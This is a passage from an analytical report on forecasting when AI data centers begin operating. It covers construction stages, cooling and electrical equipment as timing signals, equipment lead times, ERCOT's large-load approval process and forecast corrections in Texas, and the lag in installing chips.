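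Meta found another way to avoid the wait for a permanent building. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Mark Zuckerberg set aside the designs that Meta had refined over a decade and had staff put chips in tents in New Albany, Ohio, the site of Prometheus. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes the tents as long, aluminum-framed buildings covered in waterproof, puncture-proof fabric and designed to withstand hurricanes. SynMax dates land clearing for one group of tents to April 27, 2025, and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later. It calls this the fastest project to come online in its 2025 data.

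Epoch AI's evidence from New Albany is less favorable to tents. Clearing for a northern group of tents had begun by June 1, 2025, and at least one had a finished roof by October 14, four and a half months later. The other four in that first group had roofs by mid-January. But the first tents Epoch AI counts as operational are four in the southern group, where infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents on August 31, 2026. The gas power plant for the northern tents still wasn't ready, though some of those tents had had roofs since the previous autumn. SynMax doesn't name the site of its record project, but if it is New Albany, the two trackers disagree about when the chips started running. Either way, tents shorten the shell stage but not the wait for power.

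A record like this is a poor guide to build times at a company's other sites. SynMax found that the 11 Meta projects it followed took longer on average than the industry norm. At Hyperion in Louisiana, where Meta is building permanent structures, crews began clearing land in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, the first two roofs were finished by April 2026, 16 months later. One of the Ohio tents reached the same stage in under five months. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company, and it excludes the tents and the most extreme delays from its medians.

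Amazon's build times also vary, even without tents. Its three campuses in the table took 16, 21 and 27 months, so a forecast based only on New Carlisle would have been eight months too early on average for the other two. This is partly a selection effect, because a record site is usually one where little went wrong, and the next site will probably have ordinary luck. Forecasters should start from the usual time for the construction method and adjust only slightly toward the company's best result.

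### What stops a build

In late 2024 Microsoft had crews on three parts of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The first phase covered 215 acres. Construction had also started on 115 acres to the west, and earthwork on another 791 acres. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped work on the 115-acre and 791-acre areas. A spokesperson quoted by Wisconsin Public Radio said the company was reviewing the project's scope and "recent changes in technology", while the village said Microsoft wanted to incorporate new designs.

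Work restarted, then stopped again by March, this time without a stated reason. Excess capacity was one possible reason. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Halts Work On Future Phases of Wisconsin Data Centers* (2025) noted that the investment bank TD Cowen had reported in February that Microsoft had canceled at least two data center leases and might have more capacity than it needed. Microsoft was not breaking any promise to the village, because a 2023 agreement gave it until July 2030 to start a second phase. In overhead images, a pause for redesign looks the same as a decision to scale back. Work on the first phase continued throughout.

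It turned out to be a delay. Microsoft scheduled foundation and steel work on the second phase to begin in November 2025, and in March 2026 it gave early 2028 as the completion date. In early 2026 it also won approval for 15 more buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft's $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). By May, crews northwest of the first two buildings were regrading ground they had graded for the old design, to make room for nine buildings of a new design. Epoch AI expects those nine to open in May 2028, two years after the regrading. A forecaster who looked at the site in January 2025 and added two years would have predicted January 2027.

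### Cleared land and first structures

Developers can clear land before they have settled on a design, a tenant or a source of power. Steel has to fit a particular building, so by the time it goes up, the developer has chosen the design and usually paid for a lot of material. Changing the plan then costs much more than regrading the land.

Forecasting from the first structure also avoids one of the least predictable waits, the time between clearing and construction. That wait was eight weeks for Meta's tents and about four months for the first Abilene buildings. In Wisconsin, Microsoft's contractor was putting up steel by late February 2024, seven months after clearing began. At Hyperion, an image showed foundations under way ten months after clearing began. The next stage, up to a finished roof or shell, has varied less in the few cases with good dates. Hyperion's first roofs were complete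 six months after that image, and the shell of Fairwater's second building was nearly finished about eight months after an image of its foundation. SynMax measures its forecasts from the first structure for much the same reason.

Concrete slabs fall between the two. CIO Influence reported that the tracking firm Aterio saw activity resume on slabs that had been idle for about seven months at Lyle Creek, one of three Microsoft sites in North Carolina. Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* puts the three sites at 15 buildings and close to 800 MW in total. Aterio thinks the first of them is unlikely to open before the third quarter of 2027 and considers the following winter more realistic.

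Analysts can disagree even about whether a site has foundations. One Epoch AI entry for New Carlisle reports that several foundations were visible in May 2026 at the site of Buildings 19 to 32. Another, from June 3, describes the same ground as bare, with no foundations yet. Epoch AI projects an opening date of March 2028, which is 22 months after May 2026, the time that earlier buildings on the campus took from a similar state. If the June entry is right, that 22-month period had not started by June 3.

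## Cooling and electrical equipment: signs that a building is nearly ready

When a building's roof is finished, the building still has no equipment inside to power or cool the chips. During fit-out, crews bring in transformers and switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that distribute power and cut it off in a fault) and connect the generators and cooling equipment. Forecasters allow a standard time for this work and for commissioning, then adjust that estimate based on the equipment outside the building.

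### The 150-day rule

Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI estimates a building's first operation in two steps:

1. It takes the date when crews finished the roof and adds 150 days to cover interior fit-out, rack installation and networking.
2. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, it postpones the date until there is evidence of both.

If crews finished the roof on date *R*, and *E* is the first date with evidence of both cooling and power, the estimate is

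T = max(*R* + 150 days, *E*).

*Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's log of a campus in Nebraska, shows how cooling equipment can change an estimate. Building 2's roof was complete by about March 19, 2024, so the first step gives August 16. But on July 29 the building had only three cooling towers, which are large units that cool water by evaporating some of it. A finished building at the campus has seven, judging by a close-up in Epoch AI's methodology. Crews had only just finished the towers by November 19, so Epoch AI used that date, 95 days later than the first estimate. It did not say until April 2025 that it was confident the building was running.

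The second step probably makes some dates too early, because it allows no time between when the equipment arrives and when the building opens. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, all of Building 4's mechanical equipment seemed to be in place in an image from February 13, 2026. Equipment was still lying around the building in mid-May, and Epoch AI judged that commissioning was continuing. It estimated that first operation was on June 14, four months after the February image. Forecasters should usually add a few months for testing after late equipment appears.

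Epoch AI calls 150 days typical but gives no range. Many of the opening dates in its database can't be used to test the rule, because analysts used the rule to produce them. The table lists five buildings with some other evidence. Three of these entries come from Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's site records in September.

| Building | Roof finished | Judged operational | Time between | Evidence for the later date |
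|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, Building 4 | Between October 2025 and February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 to 8 months | Commissioning apparently under way in May |
| Google Omaha, Building 2 | About March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months | Cooling towers just finished |
| Google Arcola, Virginia | By September 2025 | June 2026 | At least 9 months | Cooling fans turning |
| Google Papillion, Nebraska, Building 3 | Early 2023 (covered but unfinished) | August 2024 | About 18 months | Building looked complete |
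| Google Midlothian, Texas | By October 2024 | April 2026 (most of it) | Up to about 19 months | Most cooling towers in place |

Only the Atlanta building is consistent with 150 days. The Midlothian interval could be much shorter than it looks, because the log has no entries between the two dates. But at Papillion, crews had installed only five of seven cooling towers more than a year after the roof covered the building. These buildings suggest that 150 days is too short for Google, but a sample of four, all Google's, doesn't show that the rule fails elsewhere. Epoch AI allows a shorter interval, three months after structural completion, at a Huawei campus in Horinger, China.

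### Cooling equipment

Chillers are the most useful outdoor equipment for timing because operators can't easily hide them, as Epoch AI points out, and because their number limits how much computing a building can run. Epoch AI uses the formula

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where the overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the servers. If a building needs 20 chillers and has 10, it can support roughly half its planned load.

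Part of a building can start running before all its cooling equipment is installed, so a forecaster who waits for the last unit will date the first capacity too late. At SAT14, a Microsoft site in San Antonio, crews were about halfway through installing chillers for the last hall of Building 1 in August 2025. According to the records in Globaia, the first two halls had probably been running for a year by then. At Midlothian, Google's permit provided for six new cooling towers, but crews extended the row further, perhaps to support chips that need more power. Epoch AI counted 69 MW as running in April 2026 and expected 103 MW once the longer row was finished.

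A building with no chillers won't open within days, but it may open within a few months. In late August 2025, a small building in Dalton, Georgia, which Core Scientific was preparing for the cloud company CoreWeave, had most of its roof but no cooling units or generators. About two months later, Core Scientific announced that the building was complete. The larger buildings in the table took longer, and "complete" may not have meant that the chips were working.

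Some buildings have no cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet a building can hold tens of thousands of chips. For these buildings, forecasters must rely mainly on the roof date and signs that construction has ended, such as paved roads and departing machinery.

### How long is left once the chillers are in

When all the outdoor equipment seems to be in place, Epoch AI usually allows another three or four months before opening. At Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, the shell, cooling and electrical equipment looked complete in early May 2026 and little work remained, so it allowed three months. At Gallatin, Tennessee, where construction machinery still surrounded a building with complete cooling, it allowed four months. The opening dates for both sites in Globaia are based on these allowances, so they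 can't be used to check whether the allowances are accurate.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is a better-documented case. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) used satellite images to date the end of construction on the first two halls to mid-January 2026. Microsoft started up the equipment about three months later, in April, and announced on June 23, about five months after construction ended, that the facility was fully operational. When SynMax flew a thermal camera over the campus on August 20, only some sections of one hall's cooling array were warm, which suggests a partial or still rising load. The other hall has cooling units on its sides, so the thermal images could not show whether it was running.

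Heat is better evidence than the equipment itself because chips produce heat when they run. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* uses the temperature of heat exchangers, the outdoor units that release heat from the cooling water, to judge whether a building is computing or idle. Warm exchangers don't prove that AI work is under way, because engineers also produce heat when they test a building. SynMax treats them as proof, even though its own analysts expect the first heat from a new building to come from commissioning.

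Ordinary pictures sometimes contain similar clues. Satellites record each color at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears in an image. Epoch AI used these smears, along with direct observation, to establish that Google's Arcola building was running. At Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, China, a December 2025 image showed snow in the fan openings of some newly installed chillers, which warm air would have melted if the chillers had been working. At Lake Mariner in New York state, Epoch AI counted a second building as operational from March 31, 2026, partly because its developer had said half of it was already running. But drone video from May 8, also described in Globaia, showed no fans moving. Snow and still fans don't prove that a building is idle, because it needs less cooling in cold weather or under a light load.

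### Generators, substations and turbines

Backup generators usually stand in a row beside the building. Their absence suggests work remains, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of cooling. At an Amazon campus in Berwick, Pennsylvania, Building 2 still lacked two generators in September 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that it opened the following January. Having every generator on site doesn't mean a building is about to open. Omaha's Building 3 had all of its generators in October 2025, though crews were still installing them, and Epoch AI put the start of operations more than eight months later. The number of generators is also becoming less informative, since many of the largest AI sites no longer have enough backup to cover their full load.

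A missing substation can delay an otherwise complete building. At SAT14, crews finished the first halls and their chillers before the on-site substation, so Epoch AI waited until July 2024 to count the halls as operational. At Zhangbei, it counted three buildings as operational after an image showed complete chillers and a large substation connected to transmission lines. A finished substation shows that power could reach the site, but the utility may not yet have approved the site to draw it.

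Where a site generates its own power, turbines or engines can matter more than the substation. A building that depends on them, such as one of Meta's northern tents in Ohio, can't open until at least some are running, and they need fuel as well as foundations. Visible exhaust is a good sign that a turbine works. But when SynMax flew over Abilene in late 2025, only one of the site's ten gas units was visibly producing exhaust, while both finished buildings were running. Those turbines were there for backup, so their inactivity didn't show whether the chips were in use.

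### Nebius in New Jersey

In March 2025 DataOne, the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus, set a schedule of 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It had no record of building data centers in the United States, but it planned to save time with precast concrete and prefabricated equipment. The shell went up quickly, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the cooling, electrical and plumbing work took much longer.

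DataOne moved its first delivery to August, and an executive later blamed late shipments from a few suppliers for a four-month job taking six months. In September the same executive said the full 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Satellite images from that month showed crews installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW. An outsider with those images could have seen that half the building was not ready, regardless of progress indoors.

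Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 MW came online around October, about three months late. Crews were still installing the second batch of chillers on December 15, so the campus ended the year with about a quarter of the promised 100 MW. The researchers think the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, four or five months late.

Globaia gives a different account of the same building. Epoch AI credited the building with no capacity in December, because the first 50 MW phase was incomplete, and with the full 50 MW in April 2026, when a sharp image showed about 30 chillers. In July 2026 several more chillers were on the ground, apparently unconnected, and Epoch AI left its estimate at 50 MW. Epoch AI also dates land clearing to May 2024, ten months before DataOne announced its schedule. A forecaster who counts the build from that announcement in March 2025 would therefore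 leave out the early site work and expect similar projects to go faster than they will.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific, the company behind the Dalton building, was also preparing a campus for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by mid-2025. A few months later it planned to add 70 MW at Denton, but reported permitting problems and design changes for Nvidia's newer GB200 servers. It now expected to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, apparently across several sites. By the summer it also cited weather and construction delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploded transformer added to its supply problems.

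On October 29, 2025, nine weeks before the year-end target, a satellite image of Denton showed several buildings without any chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the target, and say they warned clients before CoreWeave reported its earnings. Their conclusion was sound. The missing chillers alone did not rule out the target, since Dalton had apparently gone from no cooling to completion in about nine weeks, but Dalton was one 28 MW building, and Denton needed chillers on several buildings at once, followed by testing. Their firm sells forecasts, however, so it has good reason to write about its successes.

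In both cases the chillers gave only two or three months' warning. To predict a delay earlier, forecasters need to know when the developer ordered its equipment.

### Order dates and lead times

A building can't open before its equipment arrives, so an order date gives a rough limit:

earliest opening = order date + lead time + time to install and test.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one late part can halt the whole project. Analysts disagree about how many projects are being delayed by shortages.

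Large power transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission grid and a site, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by Quartz (2026). Transformers that connect a power plant to the grid took an average of 144 weeks. These averages may be out of date, although articles from 2026 still cite them. In *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, 赵 reports waits of up to four years for some special orders and expects new factories to open only around 2028.

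With an average wait, a developer who ordered a large transformer on January 1, 2026, would receive it around June 15, 2028, and would then have to install and test it. Some orders arrive sooner, so to find the earliest possible delivery date, a forecaster needs the shortest wait that any supplier would offer.

Some transformer parts can take longer to arrive than the average transformer. In *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, Patel (2026) gives lead times of two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry electricity through a transformer's metal casing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quotes of three to five years for one specialized type, which can delay delivery of the entire transformer.

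Current figures for switchgear are harder to find. The Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* gives a wait of about 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers as of late 2023 and reports similar delays for other switchgear. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues put waits for most critical equipment at more than a year and said they had stabilized somewhat. The lower-voltage switchgear inside a data center may arrive much sooner than a transmission-line breaker, so applying the 151-week figure to all switchgear would make many forecasts too late.

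Gas turbines have the longest waits. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, reports that new orders will be delivered in 2032. This agrees with the six-year lead time Wood Mackenzie gave in April 2026, as cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*. Global orders were 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW.

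赵 says transformers took 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic, while Tom's Hardware gives 24 to 30 months for high-power units before 2020. Today's average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, is far longer than the first figure but within the range of the second. The two sources are probably describing different sizes of transformer, so a forecaster has to match the lead time to the equipment on order.

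### Why a project can beat the quoted wait

A published lead time applies to a buyer who joins the back of the queue today, which the largest developers seldom do. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the biggest technology companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still deciding what to build. Others pay in advance to hold a place in a manufacturer's queue. If one buyer drops out, the manufacturer can give that slot to the next buyer, who waits less than the quoted time.

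An order may also predate the project it ends up serving. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their power to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). A forecaster who counted the turbines' lead time from the Microsoft deal would have started counting about two years too late.

Developers can also switch suppliers. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are filling gaps in the American supply of high-end electrical equipment, sometimes through US brokers, and that xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Few buyers admit to this, so outsiders may not know that a buyer's lead time is shorter. Other developers buy prefabricated modules, which arrive with much of the power or cooling equipment already assembled. These save labor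 on site and replace many separate orders with one, but the supplier can still be late, as DataOne found in New Jersey.

Developers building on-site power can often shorten the wait by choosing different equipment. Combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind used in large power plants, had waits of up to seven years, according to Cleanview. Crusoe instead bought turbines derived from jet engines for Abilene, ordering ten in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. The ten on-site units that SynMax saw in late 2025 were in place about a year after the first order. At Shackelford County, Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines. Cleanview found that waits for jet-derived turbines then grew quickly as other developers ordered them too, so Crusoe's one-year delivery is a poor guide to current delivery times. Some developers have since turned to used turbines, or to industrial boilers that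 drive steam turbines.

The limit is most useful for judging the dates of new developers that have ordered nothing. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. If the campus needed a large transformer and APR ordered one that month, an average lead time would have put delivery in late 2027. Unless APR already had the equipment or a place in a queue, its date was unrealistic from the start. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues had seen no further news of the project.

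## From grid connection to working chips

A building with all its chillers and transformers installed still can't run chips until it has live power. Energizing a grid connection requires a finished substation, a working line to it and the grid operator's permission. The load then rises in steps as technicians fill each hall with servers. Texas has unusually good data on this stage because ERCOT publishes both the load it has allowed to connect and the load it has observed running.

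### Permission to draw power

Since 2022, large new electricity users in Texas have gone through a special process, which ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes. Under the rules that took effect in December 2025, it covers sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more and has four main steps:

1. The developer applies to the local transmission utility and submits a load commissioning plan, a schedule of the steps by which demand will rise to its peak.
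2. The utility studies whether the grid can serve the site reliably, and ERCOT reviews the results. If the grid needs upgrades, the utility revises the plan to match the dates when it expects to finish them.
3. The developer signs the agreements, posts financial security and tells the utility to start building. If this takes more than 180 days, ERCOT may cancel the project.
4. ERCOT adds the site to the model its operators use, checks that the site's meters send accurate data, and completes a stability assessment. It can then approve the request to energize.

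ERCOT's review can take up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, on top of the time the utility needs for the studies. Many of these projects need a gigawatt or more, so if another large project nearby becomes firm in the meantime, the utility may have to redo a study, which can delay the campus.

Permission may cover only part of a campus. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page has one form for energizing a new site and another for raising the approved load at an existing one. Where a site is waiting for a grid upgrade, it has to stay below the limit in its plan until the upgrade is working and ERCOT agrees to the increase in writing. The usable IT power at time *t* is the smallest of three quantities:

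P(t) = min(grid limit, cooling and electrical capacity, demand of the installed chips).

The grid limit, cooling capacity and installed chips have to be compared in the same units. A grid limit of 140 MW, for example, supports 100 MW of IT power if total facility power is 1.4 times IT power. If the hall has cooling for 80 MW of IT power and chips for 50 MW, only 50 MW is in use, and a larger grid connection would not increase that.

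Permission can also come with conditions. Data centers tend to disconnect from the grid when its voltage dips briefly, and if several do so at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize it. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3,200 MW during a fault, though only if the approved sites ramped up much further. Texas's utility commission approved a rule on July 9 that requires large computing loads to stay connected through such dips. Until then, ERCOT's policy was to let a site that failed a simulated test energize, provided operators could later curtail it. An energized building may therefore not have power at every hour.

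A political decision can delay many sites at once. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects. ERCOT told developers the same day that it would have to verify data center projects before advancing them (*Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the order could cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The audit was to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026), and officials hoped to finish it by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). A forecast that treated delays at different Texas sites as independent would have underestimated the chance of so many sites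 slipping together.

### Approved load and running load

In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking requests to connect 445.8 GW of large loads by 2033. It had no studies yet for 321 GW of that. Only 9.1 GW, about 2%, had approval to energize. ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW of the approved load running and classed the other 3.2 GW as approved but not operational.

The 5.9 GW overstates how much load is running at any given time because it adds up the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded at each site. A site that once reached 100 MW but now peaks at 40 MW still counts as 100 MW. ERCOT also publishes a monthly figure, which adds up each site's highest demand in that month alone, and treats it as its estimate of how much approved load is now operational. In June 2026 ERCOT (2026) put the monthly figure at 3,966 MW, or 44% of the 8,926 MW approved, compared with 65% using the all-time peaks in the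 April figures.

The monthly peak has hardly grown. In November 2025, ERCOT (2025) recorded a peak of 3,960 MW out of 7,502 MW approved. By June 2026, approved load had risen by 1,424 MW and the peak by 6 MW. The peak was slightly higher in May, at 4,145 MW (ERCOT, 2026). Approved load was also 136 MW higher in May than in June, so ERCOT evidently reduces or withdraws some approvals.

About 29% of the load ERCOT had approved was idle in November 2025, and 35% was idle by April 2026. In December 2025, ERCOT described approved but idle load as its smallest category, under 1% of the total, and explained that developers with approval seldom wait long to energize. But that total was a queue of about 226 GW, most of it far from construction, so the small share is not evidence that approved load energizes quickly.

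Sites rarely draw all the power they are allowed to, and new ones may still be ramping up. The figures also include crypto mines, factories, and oil and gas facilities, so they don't show that a third or more of approved data centers are standing empty. In *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, Wang (2025) put data centers at 72.9% of the queue and crypto mines at 8.8%, with another 1.2% combining the two. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 474 GW of requests, some 90% of it for data centers. These are shares of the requests, and the load already running may have a very different mix.

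Crypto mines' ability to cut demand when power is scarce does not explain the low monthly figure. ERCOT's forecasters expect mines to do this on summer afternoons and evenings (Lamb and Morris, *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, 2025), but a mine that runs at full power overnight still records a high peak for the month. Sites peaking at different times does not explain the figure either, because the highest combined demand at any one moment in early March was 3,801 MW, only 2% below the sum of the separate peaks (ERCOT, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026).

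Outsiders can't use these figures to look up a single campus. ERCOT merges categories that have fewer than five customers with others to protect those customers' data.

### How ERCOT corrects for late and missing load

Utilities give ERCOT a size and an in-service date for each large load they expect. After a 2023 state law, ERCOT changed its rules to accept loads without a signed contract if an officer of the utility vouches for them in a letter. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys of utilities, the number of loads backed by such a letter in the forecast for 2030 rose from 92 to 281, and expected data center load rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW.

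ERCOT decided to discount the total. Its executives, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, compared past promises with what had happened and made three corrections:

- New large loads due between 2022 and 2024 had entered service about 220 days late on average. ERCOT moved the dates of all new large loads back by 180 days.
- Data centers due in those years had reached 49.8% of the load they requested. ERCOT cut all new data center load to 49.8%.
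- Of the letter-backed load due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. ERCOT cut all letter-backed load to 55.4%.

Suppose a utility expects a data center to draw 100 MW from January 1, 2027. The 180-day delay moves the date to June 30, 2027, or to August 9 with the full 220 days that ERCOT had observed. The data center correction reduces the load to 49.8 MW. That is the final figure if the developer has signed a contract, but if the project has only an officer's letter, the load falls again, to 49.8 × 0.554 = 27.6 MW.

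ERCOT used different corrections for different purposes. To avoid overestimating its fee income, it applied a stricter version to its forecast of energy sales, with a 365-day delay and only 20% of letter-backed load counted. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) reports that the utility commission approved a looser version for transmission planning in June 2025, under which ERCOT would count contracted loads in full and drop the 180-day delay. The table applies each version to the same 100 MW data center, assuming that the two percentages in the fee forecast multiply in the same way.

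| Forecast | With a signed contract | With only an officer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own figures | 100 MW on January 1, 2027 | 100 MW on January 1, 2027 |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast | 49.8 MW on June 30, 2027 | 27.6 MW on June 30, 2027 |
| Transmission planning | 100 MW on January 1, 2027 | 27.6 MW on January 1, 2027 |
| Fee income (energy, expressed as average load) | 49.8 MW on January 1, 2028 | 10.0 MW on January 1, 2028 |

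Haesler gives no reason for dropping the delay. At the commission's hearing, ERCOT's Kristi Hobbs said only that transmission planning had needed additional adjustments, according to S&P Global (2025). The most likely reason is that half a year matters little in a plan that extends to 2031. The utilities' total rose from 208 GW in 2030 to 218 GW in 2031, so a six-month shift would have changed the 2031 total by only about 5 GW. Power lines also take years to build, and finishing one too early usually does less harm than finishing it too late. Neither argument applies to forecasts of AI compute over the next two years, so those forecasts should keep the delay.

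The percentages are easy to misapply. At the same hearing, Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman complained that she got different totals when she used ERCOT's numbers. One possible cause is that the cuts apply only to new large loads, not to the homes and ordinary businesses in the same forecast. Another is that S&P Global describes ERCOT as discounting some projects "by" about 55%, which would leave 45%, but ERCOT cut them *to* 55.4%.

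The corrections also overlap. ERCOT counted letter-backed loads in February 2025, so a project due in December 2024 had only two or three months to appear. If it arrived 220 days late, the average delay, ERCOT had already counted it as missing. Cutting the load to 55.4% and then adding a delay counts the same delay twice. But if the 220-day average includes only projects that had already arrived, the true average is longer. All three corrections rest on projects due by the end of 2024, before any of the big AI campuses in the earlier table of build times had opened.

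Other forecasters have used ERCOT's numbers. Utility Dive reports that the firm Ascend estimated Texas load at 120 GW by assuming delays and a 55.4% success rate, compared with ERCOT's adjusted 138 GW and the utilities' 208 GW for 2030. Ascend's estimate therefore doesn't independently support ERCOT's correction.

By 2026 the utilities' figures implied a peak of about 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that ERCOT believed this was higher than future growth would be. In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to reduce it. One was a new realization rate. ERCOT would take the computing loads that utilities had listed in 2025 as due by March 1, 2026, and find out how much of that load had energized:

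realization rate = load energized by March 1, 2026 / load due by March 1, 2026.

This is a better test than the 2025 version because it covers only computing loads, all promised in the same period and due by the same deadline. However, it still counts late projects as failures. If 1,000 MW was due and 400 MW had energized by the deadline, the rate would be 40%. If another 200 MW energized in June, the rate would be 60% by the end of that month. A forecaster needs to know both how much arrives on time and how much arrives eventually.

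The other option was to use Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies many large projects together instead of one at a time. ERCOT sorts them into mature projects that keep their full allocation, those whose allocation depends on the study, and those that must wait for a later batch. It expected a little over 100 GW of the roughly 450 GW requested to fall into the first two groups. ERCOT recommended this option, and the commission adopted it on June 18, basing the new forecast on the mature projects alone.

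Batch Zero is probably the better basis for planning power lines, but it is a weaker guide to opening dates. It tests how far a project has advanced and whether the grid can serve it, but a developer who passes can still finish the building a year late. The governor's order then disrupted the timetable. ERCOT had planned to classify projects by August 7 but issued only conditional classifications on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026).

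### On-site power

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate power themselves, but in Texas this does not always avoid ERCOT. A data center that shares a grid connection with a new power plant needs the same approval as any other grid-connected data center, and the plant must go through a separate process for generators. If the plant was already in ERCOT's system on September 1, 2025, the developer also needs an ERCOT study and the utility commission's approval before the data center can draw power. A campus with no grid connection doesn't need these steps, and its load is missing from ERCOT's figures.

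Interest in shared sites has grown. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT received 17 requests to connect gas plants in 60 days, several of them tied to large loads at the same site.

The lack of a permit or a pipeline can prevent on-site power from arriving, as at Project Jupiter. On-site power can also be too unreliable at first to support the full load, because an isolated campus has only its own generators, while a grid connection draws on hundreds of power plants. If a campus needs 100 MW and has ten 10 MW generators, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all ten will be working only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 12 generators, at least ten will be working 98% of the time.

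The developer may therefore need the eleventh and twelfth generators, batteries, or a grid connection before promising a customer the full 100 MW. A forecaster who dates full operation from the tenth generator's arrival will be too early. The first few generators can still power part of the campus if the developer holds one or two in reserve.

### Installing and testing the chips

When the power comes on, the hall may contain no servers. Technicians have to bring in the racks, connect each one to power and cooling, and run network cables between them. Engineers then run the chips under heavy load to find faulty parts, and check that thousands of chips can work together on one job.

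Even a fast team will bring a 100 MW hall into service gradually rather than on a single day. Epoch AI's figures for the first two Abilene buildings, about 100,000 chips and 206 MW of IT power, imply roughly 2 kW per chip, so a 100 MW hall would hold about 48,500 chips, or some 670 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If technicians could bring ten racks a day into service, the last would start about ten weeks after the first, though the real rate varies from site to site.

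Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, and it uses this lag to guess which chips a building contains, not when the building opens. For a Google building that begins operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips, TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The usual 150 days from finished roof to first operation already include rack installation and networking, so adding another quarter would count that work twice.

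A lag of one quarter is plausible for a developer whose building is ready. Colossus 2 went from installed chillers to its first running cluster in about six weeks, and Fairwater in Wisconsin went from start-up to full operation in two to three months. These cases don't test Epoch AI's assumption directly because neither interval begins with the sale of the chips. Both companies are also among the best supplied in the industry.

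The lag can be much longer if the chips arrive before the power does. The date of first use is roughly

T = max(hall has power and cooling, chips delivered) + time to install and test.

Suppose installation and testing take 60 days and the hall is ready on June 1. If the chips arrive on March 1, they will be usable on July 31, five months after delivery. If they arrive on August 1, they will be usable on September 30, and the hall will have stood powered but empty for two months. Both kinds of delay leave a finished building with little or no load, so an outsider who sees only the building can't tell which is happening.

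Meta's northern tents in Ohio and the buildings at Project Jupiter are clear cases of buildings waiting for power. Any chips the companies had bought to match the original schedules would have had to wait or go elsewhere. There is weaker evidence of data centers with power waiting for chips. ERCOT's 3.2 GW of approved but idle load could include some, but ERCOT does not count them separately.

These delays affect a company's total computing capacity less than a single site's, because a company with several campuses can send its chips to whichever has power. They can also make estimates of a building's capacity wrong. If chips spend nine months in storage, an estimate using Epoch AI's one-quarter rule will be based on a newer generation than the building contains, and will overstate its H100-equivalents. A developer who waits for power before ordering may install newer chips than originally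 planned.

### Signs that a building is running

Meter readings would answer most of these questions, but utilities don't normally publish them for individual customers, so outsiders look for heat, changes around the building, and company statements.

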